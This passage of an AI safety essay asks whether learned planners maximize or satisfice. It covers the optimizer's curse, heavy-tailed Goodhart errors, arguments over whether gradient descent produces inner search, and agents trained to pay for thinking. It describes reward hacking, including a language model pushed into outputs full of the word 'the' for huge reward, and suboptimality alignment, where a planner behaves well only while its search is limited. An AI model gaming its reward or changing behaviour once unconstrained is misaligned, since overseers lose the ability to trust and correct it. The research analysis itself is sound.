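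Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that if someone always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The proof compares the chosen option with the one that is really best. Call them *a* and *b*:

S(a) − V(a) ≥ S(a) − V(b) ≥ S(b) − V(b)

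The first step holds because *b* has the highest true value, and the second because *a* has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate for *b*, which averages zero because *b* was the best option before anyone made an estimate. The error in the estimate for *a* must therefore average at least zero, and in practice it is usually positive.

The disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, because the choice then depends only on the errors. With independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, it averages 0.56 for two equal options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when one option clearly stands out, although less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the average disappointment from 0.22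 to 0.54 and reports that the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

Errors do less harm when the options share them. If a chess network overrates its position by the same amount after every move, its ranking of the moves doesn't change. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision-maker chooses an overrated option. If the two errors are always the same, that chance is 50%, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

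The optimizer's curse affects satisficers too. In the example with equal variances, a satisficer that accepts the first plan scoring at least one standard deviation above average overestimates that plan's value by 1.08 on average, compared with 1.09 for a planner that picks the best of ten. The satisficer's error doesn't grow with more search time, while the maximizer's rises to 3.44 when it chooses from a million plans.

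Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate before comparing them, using prior beliefs about how good options generally are. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance equals the error variance, this halves every score. The ranking stays the same, so the planner makes the same choice with a lower estimate of its value. The choice can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the prior variance is 1, plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and plan B scores 2 with an error variance of 1. The adjustment multiplies A's score by ¼ and B's by ½, giving 0.75 and 1, so B is the better choice.

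Ben-Haim describes an alternative for when nobody knows these probabilities. The decision-maker sets a required outcome and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still meet it. If *s* is the typical size of the error in an option's score, the option's robustness is (score − requirement)/*s*. Suppose option A scores 10 with *s* = 4, and option B scores 8 with *s* = 1. If the requirement is 6, A's robustness is 1 and B's is 2, so B is safer. If the requirement is 7.5, A's robustness is 0.625 and B's is 0.5, so A is safer. This rule satisfices on the outcome but maximizes robustness, so a planner can use it only if it has some estimate of how wrong each score might be.

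### When a few scores are badly wrong

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If errors have heavier tails than true values, most of the highest-scoring plans are badly overrated.

Suppose a planner scores most plans correctly, but one plan in 10,000 has a flaw that hugely inflates its score. The inflation varies so much between flawed plans that the most inflated one always scores highest, whatever its true value. The table compares this case with one where errors are normally distributed. True values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both cases.

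| Plans scored | Value with no errors | Value with normal errors | Value with rare, huge errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

With up to 1,000 plans, the planner with rare errors does better than the one with normal errors. With 100,000 plans, it almost certainly finds a flawed one, and its choice is no better than a plan picked at random. Someone who tested it only with small numbers of plans would see performance improve with every increase and could reasonably expect that to continue.

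A satisficer also becomes more likely to end up with a flawed plan as its acceptance threshold rises. At a threshold of 2, 0.4% of the plans it accepts are flawed. The share rises to 7% at 3 and 76% at 4, where fewer correctly scored plans than flawed ones pass. Weitzman's rule sets a higher threshold when evaluating each plan costs less, so a fall in the price of computation could by itself move a planner from mostly sound choices to mostly flawed ones.

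Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider plans whose scores exceed a threshold *t*, a model which they note could describe a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random. If error and value are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the value, then

E[V | V + ε ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

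In other words, plans that pass a very high threshold are on average no better than an average plan. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, their expected true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

If errors are not independent of *V*, the expected value can fall to zero as the threshold rises, even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every value of *V*. In one of their counterexamples, *V* is standard normal, plans with values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. To score 6 without error, a plan has to be six standard deviations better than average. A mediocre plan can reach the same score with an error of 5 or 6, which is only 2.5 to 3 standard deviations for the error.

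Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the scores that real reward models give. They used one model to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were roughly normal. Results for random strings were less clear, but consistent with light tails. They take this as a strong sign that the errors have light tails too, but warn that errors and true values are probably not independent. But reward models are built to score finished outputs, so a learned planner's internal evaluation could have quite different errors.

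### Candidates that are not random

These calculations all assume that the proposal process draws candidates independently and from a fixed distribution. A learned proposal process may not meet either condition. If its candidates are small variations on one idea, their scores are strongly correlated, and picking the best one raises the score only a little. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.9, the best of ten candidates averages 0.49 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 if they were independent. Even the best of two independent candidates averages more, at 0.56.

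An efficient order of search has the opposite effect. In Weitzman's full rule, the boxes can differ, so each has its own reservation price, and Pandora opens the box with the highest price first. In his example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha costs less to research, takes less time and is worth more on its own, at 55.5 after costs compared with 19.7 for omega. But the company should research omega first, because a success would end the search and a failure would still leave alpha available. That order has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

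A box's reservation price depends only on the part of its distribution above that price, so its worst outcomes don't affect when Pandora opens it. A planner that searched in this order would look first at plans with a small chance of a very high score. If some of that chance comes from errors in the evaluation, the plans most likely to have inflated scores would be among the first it considered.

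This matters for whether realistic planners are safe because they consider so few plans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that considering few plans doesn't inherently make an agent safer. He was responding to a forum post by Alex Turner, another safety researcher, who opposed designs in which an agent searches for whatever plan an evaluator rates highest. Shah took one theme of the post to be that a realistic agent generates perhaps two or three plans and chooses among those, which is very different from searching over all possible plans. He replied that those plans are presumably not random, so one has to ask how the agent came up with them.

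The arithmetic supports Shah's view. The best of three random plans scores 0.85 on average. If training shifts the proposal process so that its typical plan scores 4, with the same spread, the best of three averages 4.85, about the same as the best of a million random plans. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 2 would nearly always accept the first plan, which would score about 4. In both cases, most of the selection happened during training, before the planner compared any plans.

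Best-of-*n* still multiplies a plan's probability by at most *n*, but this limit offers little protection once training has changed the proposal process. If training raises a plan's probability of being proposed from one in a million to one in three, the limit allows a best-of-three planner to choose that plan every time.

Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case of this shift. They trained a language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its responses contained little else, and the reward rose above a billion. By then the model could produce an extreme result in a single response, without comparing candidates. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward during training would have prevented this.

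## Whether gradient training favours search that maximizes

Gradient descent does not specify how a network should choose among its plans, but there is an argument that the network will learn to take the highest-scoring one. On hard tasks, better plans earn more reward, and a planner finds better plans by comparing candidates more thoroughly. Training also favours compact algorithms, and "take the highest" seems a shorter rule than "take the first plan above 70", which includes a number that training has to tune. If these claims are right, training on hard tasks should produce maximizers.

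### The compression argument

The claim about compactness comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who use it to argue that training may produce search at all. Some tasks require a very complex policy, while training tends to favour simple ones. A network that searches can carry out a complex policy and still be simple, because its weights need only contain a method for finding good actions. In their words, a mesa-optimizer is "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing". For example, a list of every turn in a long maze is long, but a program that solves any maze is short. If training favoured short programs strongly enough, it might produce the general program even when it used only one maze. Compression helps little on a task without structure, such as classifying random noise, or on a task as simple as tic-tac-toe, where a few rules are enough for perfect play.

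Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied tasks favour search. In their toy model, an environment contains *N* situations that each need a different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of selection for itself costs *f(x)* bits, and training spreads the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation therefore receives

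(P − f(x))/N + x

The number of bits each situation receives, *x* + (*P* − *f(x)*)/*N*, is greatest where *f′(x)* = *N*. If each extra bit of search uses more of *P* than the last, a larger number of situations, *N*, therefore favours more search. Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f(x)* is *x*². With ten situations, the best *x* is 5, so search supplies only 5 of the 1,002.5 bits that each situation receives. With 100 situations, search supplies 50 of 125 bits, and with 200 it supplies all 100.

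The model measures how much selection the planner does, regardless of its stopping rule. Picking the best of 1,024 plans takes ten bits of selection, and so does accepting the first plan to pass a threshold that only one in 1,024 passes. The model is therefore an argument for demanding search, which either a maximizer or a satisficer with a high aspiration level could carry out.

### Whether better plans earn more reward

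Whether gradient training favours search that maximizes depends on how much more reward a better plan earns. In Sokoban, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a thirteen-square route earns 0.6 less than a seven-square one. In chess, AlphaZero's training gave the same reward for a narrow win as for a crushing one. On a task with a pass-or-fail reward, a planner that already passes 99% of the time can gain at most one more success per hundred attempts, however much its plans improve.

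There is some evidence that search helps networks find better plans. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) presents maze experiments in which models trained on the steps of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, did better at every scale of training than models trained only on finished solutions. But a program had supplied the search steps, so the result doesn't show that networks invent search when training rewards only the outcome. The search also took a lot of computation. Its length can grow exponentially, while the length of the plan grows only linearly.

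A more thorough search finds plans with higher internal scores, but those plans may not earn more reward. In the earlier example of rare, huge scoring errors, the chosen plan improved until the planner considered about 1,000 candidates and was much worse at 10,000. If a planner often considered 10,000 plans during training, gradient descent would favour a smaller search or a more accurate evaluation. Training would instead favour more search if the planner never considered more than 1,000, and it would not reveal the decline that occurs with larger searches.

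### The computation that search uses up

Ivan Vendrov's forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the compression argument overlooks how long a short program can take to run. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order. Programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but a network has to produce its answer with a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of memory. Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best approximate answer within such limits. Steps and memory used for search can't be used to run a better policy, so Vendrov thinks the result may well be a loose collection of heuristics.

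The arithmetic of best-of-*n* supports his view. With normally distributed scores, considering a second random plan raises the best plan's average score by 0.56 standard deviations, but considering an eleventh adds only 0.05. If the network could instead use the computation for the eleventh plan to improve every proposal by 0.1 standard deviations, it would gain more. Training might therefore favour comparing only a handful of plans.

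Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers, since training can compute useful heuristics in advance. They also point out that gradient descent improves a network gradually, whereas a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place.

Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where heuristics help little and search takes comparatively few of the network's resources. Sokoban levels are similar, so the signs of search that Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban network fit his exception and are weak evidence about tasks where heuristics work well.

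One reader suggested that a network would learn many heuristics and use them to search efficiently. Vendrov agreed that this was possible, but replied that if a network takes only a few search steps from an excellent starting point, the search contributes little to the result. John Wentworth, whom Vendrov had quoted as a proponent of the compression argument, responded to critics in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He argued that they were picturing an inefficient kind of search that generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, finds an open time and then picks a store near where they will be.

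Wentworth gave two reasons why training might produce this kind of search. The first is that there are general ways to generate heuristics, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide for the search. The second is that search can be applied recursively to subproblems, so one compact procedure can serve many purposes. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Vendrov thought the point about heuristics was a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He thought the point about subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, and he still rejected the compression argument.

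Vendrov and Wentworth were partly using different definitions of search. Vendrov counted a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, while Wentworth counted any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well. *Searching for Search*, a later forum post, concludes that researchers have clear examples of search but no good general account of it.

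Wentworth's kind of search doesn't have to maximize. The shopper looks for a time and a store that satisfy the constraints, and may never compare two complete trips. Oliver Sourbut noted in reply to Wentworth that a planner with sufficiently good heuristics can consider a single proposal, judge it good enough and act. The best reply to Vendrov therefore makes learned search more plausible, but not maximizing.

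### Stored solutions and fixed depth

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of solving problems. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to each new problem. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems to produce answers without searching. This learning takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. A chess program using tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized player would have to learn from millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best answer, while the amortized one would only reproduce the kinds of answers in its training data more accurately.

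Millidge counts almost all current machine learning as amortized, including reinforcement learning that trains a policy without a supplied planner. A purely amortized network maps a situation to an action without comparing candidates, so it neither maximizes nor satisfices an internal evaluation. Millidge expects advanced systems to combine both methods, as AlphaGo does when it starts its tree search from a network's suggestions. In such a system, only the selection made after the network's suggestions can maximize or satisfice.

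Millidge also doubts that a powerful direct optimizer can easily form inside a feed-forward network. One might form more easily across several passes, as when a language model generates text and then takes that text as input.

A fixed number of layers limits search, but it allows more than one step per layer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path between them. They found that the network processed all points in parallel, storing for each one which others could be reached from it. If one layer has established that B is reachable from A and C from B, the next can record that C is reachable from A. The distance covered can therefore roughly double with each layer. *Transformers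 Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites a matching theoretical result that the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to search reliably only when the training problems made shortcuts useless. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal was usually one or two steps away, did badly on problems that required looking five steps ahead, although its training had included some. A network trained on graphs designed to defeat heuristics was almost perfect. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out intermediate steps solved this. The researchers accepted any step on a path to the goal, so these networks had no incentive to find the best path.

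*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports similar limits in much larger models that had to plan within a single pass. Fine-tuning took GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from three planning steps to only four or five. GPT-5.4, given a few worked examples instead of fine-tuning, reached seven. Larger models mainly handled more branches rather than longer plans. Such a planner can compare many options, but only a few steps ahead, so even if it picks the option with the highest score, the scores may poorly predict how the plans turn out.

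These results concern single forward passes. Recurrent networks and language models that reason in text can compute for longer, but they also have to stop eventually.

### Whether "take the highest" is the shorter rule

A program that picks the highest-scoring plan has to store the best plan so far and its score. A satisficer has to store its threshold and a fallback in case no plan meets it, but not earlier plans. Setting the threshold to within 1% of the range of scores takes about seven bits, which is tiny in a network with millions of weights. Training could therefore favour compactness enough to produce search instead of millions of memorized answers, but not enough to determine which of these two rules the network learns.

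The difference between maximizing and satisficing can be as small as one number in the route-finding program A*. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the shortest estimated total length. If its estimates of the remaining distance are never too high, the first complete route it selects is guaranteed to be the shortest. If the programmer multiplies those estimates by 1.5, A* usually searches less, but it is only guaranteed to find a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.

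A better argument for maximizing is that problems vary. A threshold low enough for hard problems lets mediocre plans through on easy ones. Kalayci and colleagues had this difficulty setting a single threshold for different prompts. "Take the highest" works on both kinds of problem without adjustment, whereas a satisficer would need a longer rule to estimate what each problem allows. Varied tasks therefore favour maximizing over a fixed threshold, though less clearly over an adjustable one.

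It is also uncertain whether gradient descent favours short descriptions. Wentworth argues that a policy which needs fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He added that if large language models had short descriptions, researchers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance fell dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that the freedom might be spread across combinations of weights, so that few individual weights could be deleted. He also described unpublished mathematics suggesting that the solutions with the most freedom use fewer and smaller independent features, which is at least a related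 kind of simplicity. Vendrov said he would change his view if favouring small weights turned out to have roughly the same effect as favouring short descriptions.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models how networks come to either memorize their training tasks or learn a general solution. In its account, training balances a solution's accuracy on the training data against its complexity. When the tasks are very diverse, memorizing them is so complex that training favours the general solution for much longer. When they are less diverse, the network may learn the general solution first and then shift to memorizing, which fits the training data better. This supports the link that Hubinger and colleagues draw between variety and general methods, but it also shows that, with more training, a better fit can outweigh simplicity.

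Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether gradient descent would keep a compact solution. They started with small recurrent networks that solved simple language tasks perfectly, such as checking that brackets match, and trained them further with either of two standard penalties on weight size or with no penalty. In every case, the networks became less compact and did worse on test data. The description of the bracket-matching network grew from 148 bits to about 5,000.

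Much of that growth may come from how Abudy and colleagues measure length. They write each weight as an exact fraction, so 1/10 has a short description, but changing the weight slightly can make its description very long. The drop in performance is better evidence: the bracket-matching network's test loss started 0.8% above the theoretical optimum and rose to 1.0% above it without a penalty, and to 4.4% or 5.0% with one. The experiment shows that ordinary training need not preserve the most compact solution. It doesn't show what gradient descent finds from a random start, because these were small networks that began at a perfect solution.

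Neither study compared a rule that picks the highest-rated option with one that accepts any option above a threshold. The claim that gradient descent learns the maximizing rule more easily is empirical, and it remains the least tested step in the argument for maximizing.

### Two planners with the same training reward

A basic update in reinforcement learning changes the weights θ in the direction

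E[ R · ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ]

where *R* is the reward that follows action *a*, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to that action in state *s*. Actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The reward doesn't depend on how the network arrived at the action.

Hubinger and colleagues describe mazes with red doors, where a network that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. Two networks that share an internal evaluation but select plans differently can also earn the same reward.

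Suppose a delivery planner earns a reward of 1 if a parcel arrives before its deadline and 0 otherwise. Its internal evaluation of a route is the number of minutes before the deadline that it expects the parcel to arrive. Every training task offers three routes, only one of which is on time, with scores such as −10, −4 and 6. A maximizer takes the route that scores 6, and so does a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0, whatever order the routes come in. Both earn 1 on every task, so the reward does not favour either one.

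After training, the planner receives a map with 1,000 routes, of which 300 are on time. The satisficer examines routes in random order and takes the first that is on time, which it finds after three or four on average. The maximizer scores all 1,000 and takes the fastest. Suppose the fastest crosses a hospital courtyard, which no training map included and where nobody wants delivery vans. The maximizer takes that route every time, while the satisficer takes it on average once in 300 deliveries.

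Different training could have favoured one planner over the other. Suppose the reward also increased with each minute to spare, and one task in ten had two on-time routes, scoring 6 and 10. The satisficer would take the slower route in half of those tasks, losing an average of 0.2 minutes per task across all tasks. Raising its aspiration level to 8 would solve this, but the satisficer would then reject the only on-time route in the other tasks. Training would therefore favour maximizing or an aspiration level that adapts to the task. In the original tasks, a penalty for each route scored would favour the satisficer, which scores an average of two routes while the maximizer scores three.

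Even if both rules earn the same reward, training might produce one more often than the other. Two networks that behave identically can respond differently to the same update because their weights differ, and one rule may be easier to reach from a random start. An experimenter could test this by training many networks on the three-route tasks and then giving them the larger map. If nearly all took the fastest route, training would have favoured maximizing for some reason other than reward.

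### High reward and high internal scores

The argument for maximizing can run together two claims. One is that training selects networks that earn high reward. The other is that the resulting network looks for the highest score on its own evaluation. Hubinger and colleagues write both as equations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

The top line describes training as finding the weights θ whose policy does best on the base objective, such as reward. This is an idealization, since gradient descent rarely finds the best possible weights. The bottom line describes the trained planner, which chooses the policy that does best on its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an assumption, made to summarize how the two objectives relate. Replacing the bottom line with a satisficer's rule would leave the top line unchanged, so the top line can't be evidence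 for the bottom one.

Training can even favour a planner that falls short of its own best score. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that can achieve its objective by a simple strategy, which also earns reward, or by a complicated one, which does not. If more search led the planner to the complicated strategy, its reward would fall, so training would favour less search. After training, the planner might search long enough to find the complicated strategy, and its behaviour would then change. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment, because the planner behaves well only while its search is limited.

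Reward can shape when a planner stops only if the planner has some control over stopping and the timing affects its reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) studies agents that can choose thinking as an action, so training for reward also trains the decision to stop thinking. In the earlier work that the paper contrasts with this, the agent computes for a fixed number of steps before every move, so training can teach it how to use those steps but not how many to take.

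## Planners trained to pay for their own thinking

Since 2017, researchers have trained small planning agents that choose when to stop searching and lose reward for every step, and more recently they have done the same with language models that reason in text. They can then measure how the number of steps changes with the penalty per step and the difficulty of the problem.

### Learning what to imagine

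In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) built an agent that learns how to search but always searches a fixed amount. Before each real move, it makes 19 imagined moves in a world model, a network that predicts what each move would lead to. After any imagined move, it can continue from there or return to the real position and try something else, and it has to return after five moves in a row. Reinforcement learning trains the agent's choices of imagined and real moves together, but only real moves earn reward.

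The agent also receives a summary of what it has imagined. For each possible first move, the summary gives the number of times the agent has tried it, and the average and highest return of the sequences that began with it. A sequence's return combines the rewards that the world model predicts along the way with the predicted value *v* of the position at the end:

g = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

In Sokoban, the agent solved about 95% of levels after 50 million frames of training, compared with 57% for the same learning algorithm without imagined moves. Monte Carlo tree search with the agent's world model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent.

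Chung and colleagues then examined how the trained agent chose its real moves. It usually took the move with the highest imagined return or the most visits, and the highest return predicted its choice best. It tended to abandon a sequence that went badly, for example by pushing a box into a spot the box could never leave, and to follow promising sequences to the full depth. This resembles a best-of-*n* planner with a fixed budget. But the researchers had supplied the returns in the summary, and they only compared the agent's choices with them. They did not change a return to see whether the choice changed too. The returns are therefore a good but unconfirmed candidate for the agent's internal evaluation.

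Thinker makes all 19 imagined moves even if the first few solve the level, and it receives no penalty for making them. In Sokoban, agents trained with nine imagined moves did as well as those trained with 19. When Chung and colleagues gave the agent a weak policy and value function that never improved, performance kept rising as they increased the number of imagined moves to 39. They suggest that accurate value predictions make deep search unnecessary. If so, the useful amount of search changes as the rest of the network learns, which is a reason to let training determine how much the agent searches.

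### Learning when to stop

Kevin Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Thinker*, gave Thinker one more action, which ends the search, and charged it a fixed price for every action, imagined or real. If *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, *N* is the total number of actions and *c* is the price, training looks for the agent with the highest

E[ Σ r_t − cN ]

Wang, a researcher at Brown University, tested the agent on small knapsack problems. The agent chooses from nine items with different weights and values, adding one at a time to a knapsack that holds 20 pounds. The most valuable selection that fits earns a total reward of 1. In two variants, finding that selection also earns a bonus of 1 or 2.

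The table compares Dynamic Thinker with versions of Thinker that use a fixed number of steps. Wang tried six step counts, from 3 to 19, and picked the one with the highest return at each level of search penalty. Returns are reported after subtracting the penalty.

| Bonus | Price per step | Dynamic Thinker's return | Its steps per move | Best fixed return | Fixed steps per move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
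| None | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 7.9 | 0.962 | 19 |
| None | 0.002 | 0.933 | 3.0 | 0.900 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.00025 | 1.936 | 7.4 | 1.921 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.767 | 7.3 | 1.745 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 19.8 | 2.767 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 2.789 | 9.8 | 2.731 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 2.108 | 7.3 | 2.389 | 9 |

Without a bonus, Dynamic Thinker did better at every penalty on thinking that Wang tested. With a bonus of 1, it did better at all but the highest penalty, and with a bonus of 2, it did better only at intermediate penalties. Wang also reports that it outperformed an agent without search and an AlphaZero-style tree search that used 12, 25 or 50 steps per decision.

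Without a bonus, cutting the penalty per step to a twentieth raised the average search from 3.0 steps to 7.9, as expected of an agent that weighs reward against the penalty. With a bonus of 1, the search hardly changed between penalties of 0.004 and 0.00025. Either a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level or a maximizer could behave this way. Suppose each step has a one in ten chance of finding a solution worth 1 and otherwise finds nothing. Another step is then worth 0.1 on average until the solution is found, and nothing afterwards. At any penalty below 0.1, the best policy is to search until the solution is found, which takes ten steps on average. Changing the penalty is therefore weak evidence of whether a planner maximizes or satisfices when one solution is worth far more than the rest.

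Training did not always find the best trade-off. With a bonus of 2 and no penalty for search, the agent used nearly 20 steps per move and earned 2.672. The agent trained with a search penalty of 0.0005 earned 2.789, even after the penalty was subtracted. A perfect maximizer of the training objective could never do worse under a lower penalty, because it could search as it did under the higher one.

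The agent also learned to search at different times in different tasks. With no bonus and a search penalty of 0.0005, it did no search before choosing its first item and more before later ones. With a bonus of 2 and a penalty of 0.0015, it often used the maximum of 20 steps before the first item and fewer afterwards. Wang explains that one wrong item at the start can rule out the bonus, and that an agent that has already found the best selection only has to carry it out. Without a bonus, search may help more near the end, when few items still fit and the remaining problem is small enough to solve. The penalty can't explain the early search, because it was three times as high in the task with the bonus.

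### Imagined trials at different prices

Learned stopping rules are older than Thinker. Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained a system to steer a spaceship that can fire its thrusters only once and must reach a target 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. A controller network proposes a thrust and an "expert" predicts where it would take the ship. A manager network then decides whether to fire or to run another imagined trial, up to a maximum of ten. Training minimizes

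total loss = task loss + τ × number of trials

where the task loss measures how far the ship ends up from the target and τ is the price of a trial.

Imagined trials greatly reduced task loss. With five planets, an agent that fired immediately had an average task loss of 0.583. The best agent with a fixed number of trials had a loss of 0.117 when its expert was a learned simulator and 0.068 when it was an exact one. Two or three trials were enough with one or two planets, while four or five planets required at least five to eight.

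Hamrick and colleagues trained separate versions of their full system, the metacontroller, with penalties per trial ranging from 0 to 0.246. Versions trained with higher penalties ran fewer trials. Each version they examined also ran more trials on harder scenes, with difficulty measured by the loss of the agent that fired immediately. Across the penalties, the metacontroller's total loss was typically 11% lower than that of the best fixed number of trials with the learned simulator, and 15% lower with the exact one.

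The metacontroller beat the best fixed number of trials even when the penalty per trial was almost zero. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that stopping once the system has a good solution can be an advantage. One possible reason is that the system fires the last thrust the controller proposes, not the best of those it has tried, so another trial can replace a good proposal with a worse one. A best-of-*n* planner avoids this risk by keeping its best candidate.

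*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to sequences of actions. The agent chooses which imagined state to continue from and how many steps to imagine before acting, and its training objective combines reward with a penalty for imagining.

### Stopping rules from outside the planner

Engineers usually decide how long a planner searches. According to Wang, AlphaZero used 800 search steps per move during training and a twentieth of its remaining time per move when playing against a clock. Neither rule depends on what the search has found.

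A stopping rule can respond to the search without being part of the planner. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) trained a network to control a separate, hand-written planning algorithm. The planner gradually improves a route, and the network decides up to 20 times per problem whether to keep planning or act on the current route. The network can also choose a setting that finds a rough plan sooner. The two tasks were steering a vessel to treasure on the sea floor, where deeper treasure tends to be worth more, and driving a car around a race track.

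For each problem, Budd and colleagues drew a new penalty on planning and gave it to the controller as an input. In the treasure task, the same trained controller let the planner run longer when the penalty was lower. Of the three reduced versions they tested on this task, the one that received neither the penalty nor other facts about the problem did worst, because it could adapt only to the average penalty.

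The controller doesn't know exactly how good the current route is. Budd and colleagues tested another version that measured this before every decision, which increased the computation needed for thinking by 50–100%. In the treasure task, that version learned to stop very early. A satisficer has a similar problem if scoring takes a lot of computation, because it has to score a plan to know whether the plan is good enough.

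### Length penalties in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. If training rewards only the final answer, extra working doesn't lower their reward. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) mentions two models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to add 2 and 3. A length penalty reduces the reward as the working gets longer.

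Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct ones

1 − α · σ((L − mean)/sd)

Here *L* is the length of the response in tokens, and the mean and standard deviation are of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A correct answer of any length therefore earns more than a wrong one.

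Near the average length, an extra token lowers the reward by about α/(4 × sd). With α = 0.2, the reduction is 0.0005 if the standard deviation is 100 tokens, but only 0.000025 if it is 2,000. Arora and Zanette chose this scaling so that the penalty would not fall too heavily on hard questions, which require long answers. With this scaling, the pressure to be brief also never disappears, because the average falls as answers get shorter.

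A separate model was trained for each value of α. For a model with 7 billion parameters, α = 0.1 cut the average response on MATH, a standard set of math problems, from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and reduced accuracy by 1%. On harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, α = 0.2 cut the average response from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and reduced accuracy by 2%. The strongest penalty, α = 0.4, reduced accuracy more, probably because responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

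The penalty caused only part of the reduction. Training the same models without it (α = 0) also shortened their responses on MATH and AIME. Compared with that training, α = 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME, so the model kept much more of its reasoning on hard problems.

Other papers report larger reductions in response length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports 63% fewer tokens on AIME and an accuracy 6.1 points higher than the original model's, though some of that gain may come from the additional training rather than from brevity. *DLER* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, describes a method that simply cuts responses off at a maximum length. The method shortened responses by more than 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods. The researchers attribute earlier losses of accuracy to poor training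 techniques, not to the simplicity of the penalty. However, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once responses become shorter than the model needs.

Xiang and colleagues tested directly whether effort still rises with difficulty. Their own method charges more per token for questions that the model usually answers correctly:

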